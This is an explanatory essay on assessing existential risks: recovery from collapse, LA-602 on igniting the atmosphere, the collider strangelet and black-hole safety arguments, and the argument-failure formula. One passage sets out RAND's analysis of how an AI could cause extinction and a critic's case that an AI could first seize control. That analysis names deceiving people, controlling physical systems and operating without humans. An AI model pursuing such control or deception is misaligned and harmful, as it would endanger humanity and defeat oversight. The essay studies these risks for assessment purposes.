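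To argue that nuclear war could cause extinction, someone would have to explain what would kill the last billion people, including those in Australia. Fallout and fighting over food might add to the deaths, but neither would obviously reach everyone. In the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that it is unclear how plausible nuclear war is as a cause of extinction. Extinction could also come later, if the survivors never rebuilt and another disaster killed them.

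### Would survivors recover from a collapse?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open question whether humanity would recover from the collapse of civilisation. If recovery is unlikely, any disaster big enough to destroy civilisation is an existential threat, but if it is very likely, only the few hazards that could reach and kill everyone matter much for extinction.

History gives some grounds for optimism about recovery. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but within a few centuries the population was larger than before. People developed farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a single lucky event. And humans lived without farms or cities for most of their existence, so losing civilisation would not in itself end the species.

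But none of these is a close precedent for a modern collapse. The Black Death left fields, tools and governments behind, and most survivors already knew how to farm. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, disease and conquest may have killed around 90% of the indigenous population. The peoples survived, but the Aztec and Inca states fell, and much of the later population growth came from settlers. A worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected region to send help or settlers. Most people in rich countries could not feed themselves without machinery, and earlier generations have already used much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. Survivors would have some advantages over the first farmers, including scrap metal, books and improved crops, although varieties bred for fertiliser and irrigation may do badly without them.

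I would not put a number on the chance of recovery, and neither side has the evidence to justify a confident one. The historical record is better evidence that the species would survive than that industrial civilisation would return. It also provides little evidence about losing 99% of the population, since the best-documented recoveries followed much smaller losses.

Recovery might depend partly on geography. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places are most resilient to global catastrophes, identifies isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government as common advantages. Australia is resilient to the widest range of disasters, but it still needs trade and international cooperation, and no place is resilient to everything. A researcher who assumes that some people in Australia would survive should therefore check whether the hazard would spare what they depend on.

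### Losing the future without dying out

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify only threats of extinction, so they leave out a permanent collapse or dictatorship unless it leads to extinction later on.

The four tests help much less here. One surviving community would show that a disaster had not caused extinction, but no observation a century later could show that a collapse or a dictatorship will last forever. The assessor has to make a value judgement about which prospects matter and predict how societies will behave over thousands of years.

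It is easier to ask what would prevent recovery, and whether that obstacle could wear out. To block recovery permanently, a dictatorship would have to survive its leaders' deaths, succession disputes and rebellions. After a collapse, the obstacle might be a fuel shortage, which people might slowly overcome by using wood and water power. A claim that the damage would be permanent is only a guess unless someone can describe a lasting obstacle. If someone can, the claim deserves serious attention even when no one can say how likely it is. Assessors should report this judgement separately from their estimate of extinction, because the two rest on different kinds of evidence.

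### RAND's attempt to describe extinction by AI

The RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an unusually direct attempt to analyse the last stage. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to, and examined three means it might use.

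Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. He explains in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team was more worried about pathogens. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule this out as an extinction risk or say whether it was a likely one.

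The third means was geoengineering, specifically heating the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes could make the Earth uninhabitable, and the gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Unlike the effects of nuclear war, the heat would reach everyone and outlast any store of food. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called it "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

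In every case, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without people. The last is a constraint for now, because a pandemic that killed the people who run power stations would probably also shut down the AI. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

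The method is useful in fields other than AI because it requires the assessor to explain how the last people would die. But analysing three means one at a time can't rule out others. The team accepted that an attacker might combine them, for example by using nuclear weapons on places that a pathogen had missed. They also recognised that a disaster could leave a viable population and still lead to extinction, because the survivors would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

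*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, raised a different objection. It argued that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and then take as long as it liked to kill the rest. It cited the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population. Commenters replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to means of extinction, and that the critics should have offered a concrete example of their own.

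The critics are right that loss of control is a separate route, and it could permanently ruin humanity's prospects even if nobody died. Their Dutch example supports this less than it seems to, because a German army was already in the country when the bombs fell, and the critics don't explain what an AI would have in place of an army. Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. An AI that could run essential machinery, deceive people and do without human help would already have much of the control that the critics fear. The main disagreement is about how hard it would be for an AI to gain those abilities, and estimates of how many people would survive a nuclear war or a pandemic can't settle that.

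## Can theory or nature's record rule the worst case out?

If a pathway might end in extinction, the best thing an assessor can do is show that it is impossible. Physicists have tried this in two ways. One is to show that known laws forbid some step in the pathway. The classic case is the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. The other is to show that the same process has already happened many times in nature without catastrophe, and the best cases are the fears about particle colliders.

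### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. The best-known written answer is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, the year after the first test.

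Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread around the world. But it can spread only if each new region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei share their energy with electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes.

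Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the two rates. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For their worst case, they assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch, that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of an especially energetic reaction, and that all the energy stays where the reaction happens.

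Even then, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). The true factor should be larger, because they had deliberately overstated the gains. If they had used best guesses instead, a factor of 1.6 would be alarmingly small.

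They also asked how much air a bomb would have to heat. The particles from a fusion reaction travel some way before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a small fireball. A dangerous fireball would need a radius of about 57 metres, and heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy from the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of fuel, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, because it would lose less of its energy as radiation. But in such a large fireball, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off even more of their energy.

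The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But they conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive contamination. They considered further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

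Bethe was more confident. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Bethe considered the analysis definitive because no plausible event could create the conditions for ignition. LA-602 contains no estimate of probability, so it can't be the source of the "three in a million" chance that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly quoted later.

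Bethe's confidence seems justified for the reaction the report analyses, since the argument doesn't depend on knowing the true fusion rate. Ruling out ways of burning that nobody has described is harder, because any calculation of this kind can only exclude the pathways included in it.

### Nature's collisions and the decay of empty space

Theory gives less reassurance when an experiment reaches energies that physicists haven't explored. But high-energy collisions have happened in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, constantly hit planets, stars and one another.

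One fear about colliders is vacuum decay. Empty space has a structure that could in principle exist in several states, much as water can be liquid or solid. If the present state is not the most stable one, a violent enough collision might trigger a change to another, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees worked out how many natural collisions could already have triggered such a change. They counted those in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which a change moving at light speed would have reached us by now.

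If *N* natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/*N*. A collider that makes *n* similar collisions therefore has at most about an *n*/*N* chance of causing one.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues updated this calculation for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Their paper is based on a review that the laboratory's director commissioned. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. Nature had produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei, which gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

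RHIC collides gold, though, and heavy nuclei such as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. When Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this, the bound rose to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. They had no direct measurements of such heavy nuclei at the relevant energy, so they extrapolated from lower energies. Even if the extrapolation overestimated the number of natural collisions by a factor of a billion, the bound would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

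Hut and Rees also considered collisions between single protons, which have happened often in nature at energies up to 10⁸ TeV (a TeV is a million MeV). That is about seven million times the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the largest collider yet built.

### Five conditions for a strangelet disaster

The danger that received most attention at RHIC was the strangelet. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that would also contain many quarks of a third kind, called strange quarks. The fear was that a strangelet might absorb ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself. Kent lists five things that would all have to be true:

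1. Strange matter is stable. It may exist under the enormous pressure inside neutron stars, but searches for it elsewhere have found nothing.
2. Some stable strangelets have a negative charge. A positive one would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and repel other nuclei, as an ordinary nucleus does. Theory strongly favours a positive charge.
3. RHIC can make a negative strangelet that lasts long enough to do harm. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so physicists have compared this to making an ice cube in a furnace.
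4. The strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then absorbs nuclei in a runaway reaction. Each nucleus would make its charge positive, and it would have to capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another.

Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but he thinks the last two would be plausible if those three were true. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that a strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. The strangelet might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

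To see how strong the case against the third condition is, consider a strangelet with 20 baryons (particles the size of a proton or neutron) and 22 strange quarks, which would give it a charge of −1. Experiments at lower energies suggest that each extra baryon in a clump makes the clump about 50 times rarer. Physicists estimate that each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. Clumps of two baryons appear about once per collision, so the expected number of these strangelets per collision is roughly

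0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

Over RHIC's planned lifetime, that comes to a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Jaffe and colleagues consider this a generous overestimate, because it assumes that the clump always rearranges itself into strange matter. But the calculation extends a pattern in ordinary nuclei to an object nobody has seen. Dar and colleagues also doubted that RHIC could make strangelets, but they did not think theory could settle the question, so they looked for evidence that depended less on it.

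### Why the speed of a strangelet matters

The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and its rocks contain iron. Over five billion years, cosmic-ray iron has struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times at energies that earlier accelerators had reached. If any of those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be a small lump of strange matter.

The weakness of this argument is that collisions on the Moon and at RHIC can leave their products moving at very different speeds. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a nucleus that is almost stationary, so anything the collision makes is likely to keep moving forward, often at close to the speed of light. RHIC's beams meet head-on with equal energy, so their momentum cancels and they could make a strangelet that hardly moves.

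Strangelets, like nuclei, should be fragile, so a slow one is more dangerous because it is less likely to break up when it hits something. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving a collision with a nucleus. A faster one would probably break up before it stopped. So if collisions make strangelets only at the slow centre of the debris, RHIC might produce a dangerous one even if every strangelet made on the Moon has broken up.

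Jaffe and colleagues thought this pattern very unrealistic. They expected some strangelets to emerge at nearly the speed of the struck nucleus, which on the Moon means nearly at rest. In their calculation, a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. That reduces the 10²⁸ collisions to an effective 10²². Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10²² gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

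Dar and colleagues avoided the problem by looking for head-on collisions in nature. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy rarely meet head-on, but space is so large that it still happens. A slow strangelet from such a collision would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars, and some of that gas later collapses into new stars. A strangelet caught in a new star would consume it, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova.

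Suppose *p* is the chance that one such collision makes a slow strangelet. By their estimate, the gas that forms a star like the Sun would have collected about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets in the ten billion years before the star formed. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* of them each year. Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argued that strangelets could not account for more than half that number without anyone noticing. So

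2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* < 0.0025,

which means that *p* is less than 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. They also considered the possibility that a strangelet would eat a star too slowly to cause an explosion. On their most pessimistic assumption about the speed, the bound became a hundred times weaker.

The bounds vary enormously depending on which natural collisions the assessor accepts as comparable:

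| What survived | Collisions accepted as comparable | Upper bound for RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron on iron, at earlier accelerators' energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The Moon | Gold-like nuclei on iron, at earlier accelerators' energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Moon | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| The Moon | Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1, so no bound at all |
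| Stars (Dar and colleagues) | Lead on lead, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stars, if strangelets eat them slowly | Lead on lead, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stars (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron on iron, at earlier accelerators' energies | 10⁻²¹ |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the bounds from lower energies because both theory and experiments suggested that strangelets become harder to make as the energy rises. They also thought iron was heavy enough to be a fair substitute for gold. Their argument loses most of its reassurance for someone who rejects both judgements.

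Each of these figures is an upper bound, not an estimate, as Kent stresses. A bound of 1 in 100,000 means that this piece of evidence can't rule out a risk that high that RHIC would destroy the Earth, though the actual risk could be far lower.

The evidence from stars also has a gap, because a strangelet could last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star could form around it. Such a strangelet would vanish harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing. This gap doesn't affect the Moon argument, since a slow strangelet on the Moon would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. But both arguments fail if strangelets are short-lived and collisions only make slow ones. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that no purely empirical limit was totally satisfactory under worst-case assumptions.

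They replied that the assumptions needed to escape the bounds are contrived and don't make strangelets more likely. That reply is good, but it relies on theory. Nature's record was therefore not really an independent check on the physics, because physicists needed theory to decide which natural collisions counted.

Dar and colleagues calculated that the same method would give a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller for lead collisions at the next machine, the LHC, which would have about 30 times the beam energy. They recommended either tightening the limits derived from stars or relying more on the theory of the collisions.

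### What our own survival can't tell us

All the arguments so far infer from the absence of past disasters that disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that this inference is flawed when the disaster would have killed everyone who could make the inference. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to ask how common they are would be living on a planet that had escaped them.

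*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model in which a catastrophe has a probability *P*, and humans survive it (or still evolve after it) with a probability *Q*. Among the observers who exist today, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Suppose half of 1,000 planets suffer a catastrophe, and one in ten of those still ends up with observers. Then 500 planets escape and 50 recover, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers across the 550 planets might think the chance of a catastrophe was 9% when it was 50%. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, no observer will find one in their planet's past, however common such catastrophes are.

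This is a serious problem for the vacuum-decay argument, because a single decay in our past light cone would have prevented us from existing. It may also affect the Moon argument, since converting the Moon to strange matter would probably have released enough energy to kill everything on Earth.

The best evidence comes from objects whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom note that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and that astronomers can see many very old stars. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way, because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

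For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If destruction strikes regions of space at random, once every *τ* years on average, the chance that a region survives for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). If *τ* is small, few regions survive for long, so most observers should appear early, on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years.

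They rounded this to at most one sterilising catastrophe per billion years. They then applied the RHIC review's claim that natural events would trigger such a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. That gave an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year for the risk from accelerators.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent rejects both steps of the argument. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that formed early. We could then learn nothing about the rate from the Earth's formation date. The argument works only if a catastrophe can also ruin a region before its planets form, which an asteroid or a passing strangelet would not normally do.

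This objection is correct for most of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, but it is much weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it had planets yet. Vacuum decay was the only danger for which they needed the formation date, so their billion-year bound may still hold for it. The figure for accelerators is less secure. Kent notes that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC review supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000. Nobody had shown that the chance that those assumptions were true was small compared with 10⁻¹², so the accelerator bound does not follow.

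### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was preparing to start the LHC, the main worry was that it might make black holes. The LHC could not make one under ordinary gravity, but it might under some theories that add extra dimensions of space, which make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave three arguments that these black holes would be harmless. The second and third arguments each assume that the one before has failed.

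Giddings and Mangano begin with the expectation that any such black hole would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes lose energy as radiation, and a tiny one should last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano concede that his original derivation used some apparently invalid assumptions, but later physicists reached the same result by other methods. Decay is also expected more generally because, in quantum mechanics, an object decays unless some conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles.

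Suppose that is wrong and the black holes are stable. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more than enough energy to make the same black holes. Because these would form mostly from electrically charged quarks, many would start out charged. Any charged object loses energy as it passes through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop ones well above 100 TeV, far heavier than any the LHC could make. Both have lasted for billions of years, so charged black holes can't be dangerous.

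The remaining case is black holes that lose their charge without decaying. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they examined it anyway. Neutral black holes produced by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival doesn't show that such black holes are harmless. Most of the black holes made at the LHC would also escape, but a few might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to capture them.

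A trapped black hole grows faster if gravity returns to its ordinary strength at a greater distance, because the black hole can then pull in matter from farther away. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life of about five billion years to do significant damage. If it is greater, the Earth could be in danger sooner, in some scenarios within tens of thousands of years.

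The survival of white dwarfs rules out those dangerous versions. These dead stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast neutral black hole. If gravity stayed strong beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know are more than a billion years old. This range overlaps the one in which black holes would grow too slowly to matter, so together the two ranges include every case.

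Giddings and Mangano chose simplifications that made the danger look greater. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside the stars. They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are mainly heavy nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons of the same energy, although the evidence pointed toward protons.

Neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, provide a further check. Their magnetic fields keep out many cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars with an ordinary star orbiting nearby. Cosmic rays would hit the ordinary star, and any neutral black holes they made could cross the magnetic field and enter the neutron star. This check is less certain than the white dwarf check because it depends more on what the cosmic rays consist of.

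This is a stronger case than the one for RHIC. It includes a test for neutral black holes, which the older argument about the Earth and the Sun could not exclude. The evidence from white dwarfs also avoids the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom identified, because the destruction of a distant white dwarf would not have harmed us.

### When does a natural precedent count?

These cases suggest four conditions that a natural precedent has to meet:

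- Nature must have run the same process, in every respect that affects the harm. A fast strangelet on the Moon may be no guide to a slow one at RHIC.
- The product must have reached something it could destroy. Neutral black holes that fly through the Earth tell us nothing about one that stays inside it.
- The natural trials must greatly outnumber the planned ones. For gold-like nuclei at RHIC's energy, the Moon's effective total was no larger than RHIC's own, so it gave no protection.
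- A catastrophe must have left evidence that living observers could find.

These conditions are much harder to meet outside physics. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds do not generally apply to disasters that only certain technologies make possible, and give engineered microorganisms as an example.

Natural pathogens come closest to being a risk that nature's record can rule out. Viruses and bacteria have mutated and infected people for as long as humans have existed, and none has wiped us out. But we would not be here if one had, so other species are better evidence. They are less reassuring, because a fungal disease has helped to drive many species of frog extinct. The human record also comes mostly from small, scattered populations without air travel.

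How much we can infer from this record about a laboratory pathogen depends on the experiment. If researchers introduce a mutation that is already common in wild strains, something similar has probably already happened in nature. That is probably not the case if they combine changes that evolution would rarely produce together, or that would normally die out because they kill the host too quickly. The modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice shows that researchers can create such a combination by accident.

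Mirror bacteria fail the first condition because, as far as anyone knows, there have been no natural trials. Even if mirror cells existed near the origin of life and died out, they would not have met animals whose immune systems might fail to recognise them. Assessors can still use natural precedents for parts of the pathway, such as how bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. But they cannot use them to rule out the whole pathway, and nothing in immunology or ecology is as exact as the energy balance in LA-602.

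Advanced AI has no good natural precedent either. Evolution has produced intelligent animals, but never one that could copy itself onto thousands of machines. The closest comparison is our own species, whose spread was bad for many others. Developers have a growing record with weaker AI systems. Evidence from weaker collisions was useful for assessing strangelets because theory predicted that stronger collisions would be less likely to make them. Nobody has a theory predicting that AI becomes less dangerous as it becomes more capable, so a good record with weaker systems can't rule out a catastrophe with stronger ones.

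## How far can a tiny probability be trusted, and how small must it be?

When physicists report that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, they mean that this is the chance if their argument is right. But people make mistakes far more often than once in a billion arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg therefore asked in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) how likely a catastrophe is once we allow for argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong.

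### The argument-failure formula

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total chance of catastrophe is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* and *A*) + *P*(*X* and not *A*).

The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is the chance that the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. The same goes for an unsound argument. So

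*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) *P*(not *A*),

where the vertical bar means "given". A safety report provides only *P*(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe given that its own argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts that chance at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed we think a catastrophe is unlikely, and we put that at 1 in 1,000 too. Then

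*P*(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a lower figure in the report would make little difference. Even if the report had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the probability would still be one in a million.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the main study of black holes at the LHC, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics might justify such a figure if every step is right. But the overall probability of disaster is that low only if the chance that a mistake has hidden a real disaster is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody reasons that reliably.

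The correction matters only for small probabilities. If the possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 percentage points, an estimate of 10% becomes 10.001%, but an estimate of 0.001% doubles to 0.002%. The stakes also have to be high for the correction to matter, since few people would care about an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish three things that have to go right. The theory has to be adequate, which means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is adequate for predicting an asteroid's path, although it isn't exactly true. Someone then has to build an adequate model of the particular case, such as the positions and speeds of the asteroid and the Earth, and do the calculation correctly. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that the argument is sound is

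*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*M*|*T*) × *P*(*C*),

where *T* means that the theory is adequate, *M* that the model is adequate and *C* that the calculation is correct.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failure of theory. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. He left out the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, so checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the error.

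Before the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, American scientists expected their hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million. The theory was good, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and those reactions supplied much of the energy. Fallout landed on inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

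The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb worked at Los Alamos, where physicists had written the report on igniting the atmosphere eight years earlier. Those physicists exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses to guard against one kind of error. But exaggerating a known reaction does not protect against a reaction that everyone has left out, as happened with Castle Bravo. This is why Ord and colleagues think conservative assumptions are not enough.

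Calculation errors are the easiest kind to count. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know a life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues expect risk assessors to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, so they consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the error rate for a simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying. In another case, scientists retracted five prominent papers because a data-processing mistake had reversed the handedness of the protein structures they reported.

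Small error rates add up in a long argument. Dar and colleagues used exploding stars to derive a risk bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for RHIC, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is 150,000 times the bound. Kent found mistakes in how different versions of the RHIC papers stated the risk. In 2015 he also had to correct his own critique, which had doubled one of the bounds.

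Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often whole arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flaws should be higher still.

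This is weak evidence about a collider report, because physics may be less error-prone than biomedicine, over a third of the retractions were for misconduct rather than honest mistakes, and a report on whether an experiment could destroy the world gets more checking than an ordinary paper. The RHIC review is more relevant. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that our survival is poor evidence of safety. This was a gap in an argument that several excellent physicists had checked, although filling it did not reveal any danger.

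### What if the argument is wrong?

The hardest number to estimate is *P*(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flaw in a safety argument only returns us to the estimate we would have made without the argument, and that estimate varies from case to case. If the evidence from exploding stars turned out to be worthless, a strangelet disaster would still require several unlikely things to be true about strange matter. But if someone had argued that a lethal laboratory virus couldn't spread between people, and the argument was wrong, we might be very worried.

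Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 only to illustrate the method. If a critic chose one in a billion instead, the report's figure would hardly change. But the critic would need an argument for such a low number, and that argument might also fail.

A second argument for safety can still help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the chance of catastrophe if both fail is still 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million, so the possibility of error adds one in a billion to the risk, compared with one in a million for a single argument. But if they share an assumption, so that whenever one fails there is a 1 in 10 chance that the other fails too, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the second argument reduces the added risk only tenfold.

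Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's study of the LHC for using this kind of backup, with three arguments that each cover the failure of the one before. The three are not completely independent, because all rely on assumptions about how gravity behaves at short distances. Kent points out that the theory and the astronomical bounds for RHIC were not fully independent either. Having another team repeat the work is a good way to catch arithmetic mistakes, but it would not have exposed Kelvin's error if that team believed the same physics.

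### Three objections to the method

Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion should raise the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. If a flaw in the argument leaves a 50% chance that the experiment is perfectly safe and a 50% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000, the average risk is 1 in 2,000, which is 500,000 times one in a billion. Doubt should likewise lower an estimate that is extremely close to certainty. With an estimate of 40%, however, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the danger as understated it.

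Another worry is that the method forbids everything, since nobody can prove beyond all possibility of error that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping the pencil and not dropping it are equally likely to destroy the world, because neither has any plausible way of doing so, and the two risks cancel out. They also point out that we can know some tiny probabilities perfectly well, and that running a lottery depends on this.

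The reply is convincing for pencils, but it is less clear how it applies to an experiment with an imagined, far-fetched route to disaster, because anyone can imagine such a route for almost anything. The formula is useful only after the assessor has judged whether each step is physically possible, and it can't help with that judgement.

Finally, *Probing the Improbable* might itself contain a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it does, and that we should really have taken the report's one in a billion at face value. The estimate is then

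0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still about a hundred times the report's figure. Even someone who thinks Ord and colleagues are probably wrong should therefore raise the estimate a lot.

### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton of the wartime bomb project reportedly had an answer to how small the corrected probability must be. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

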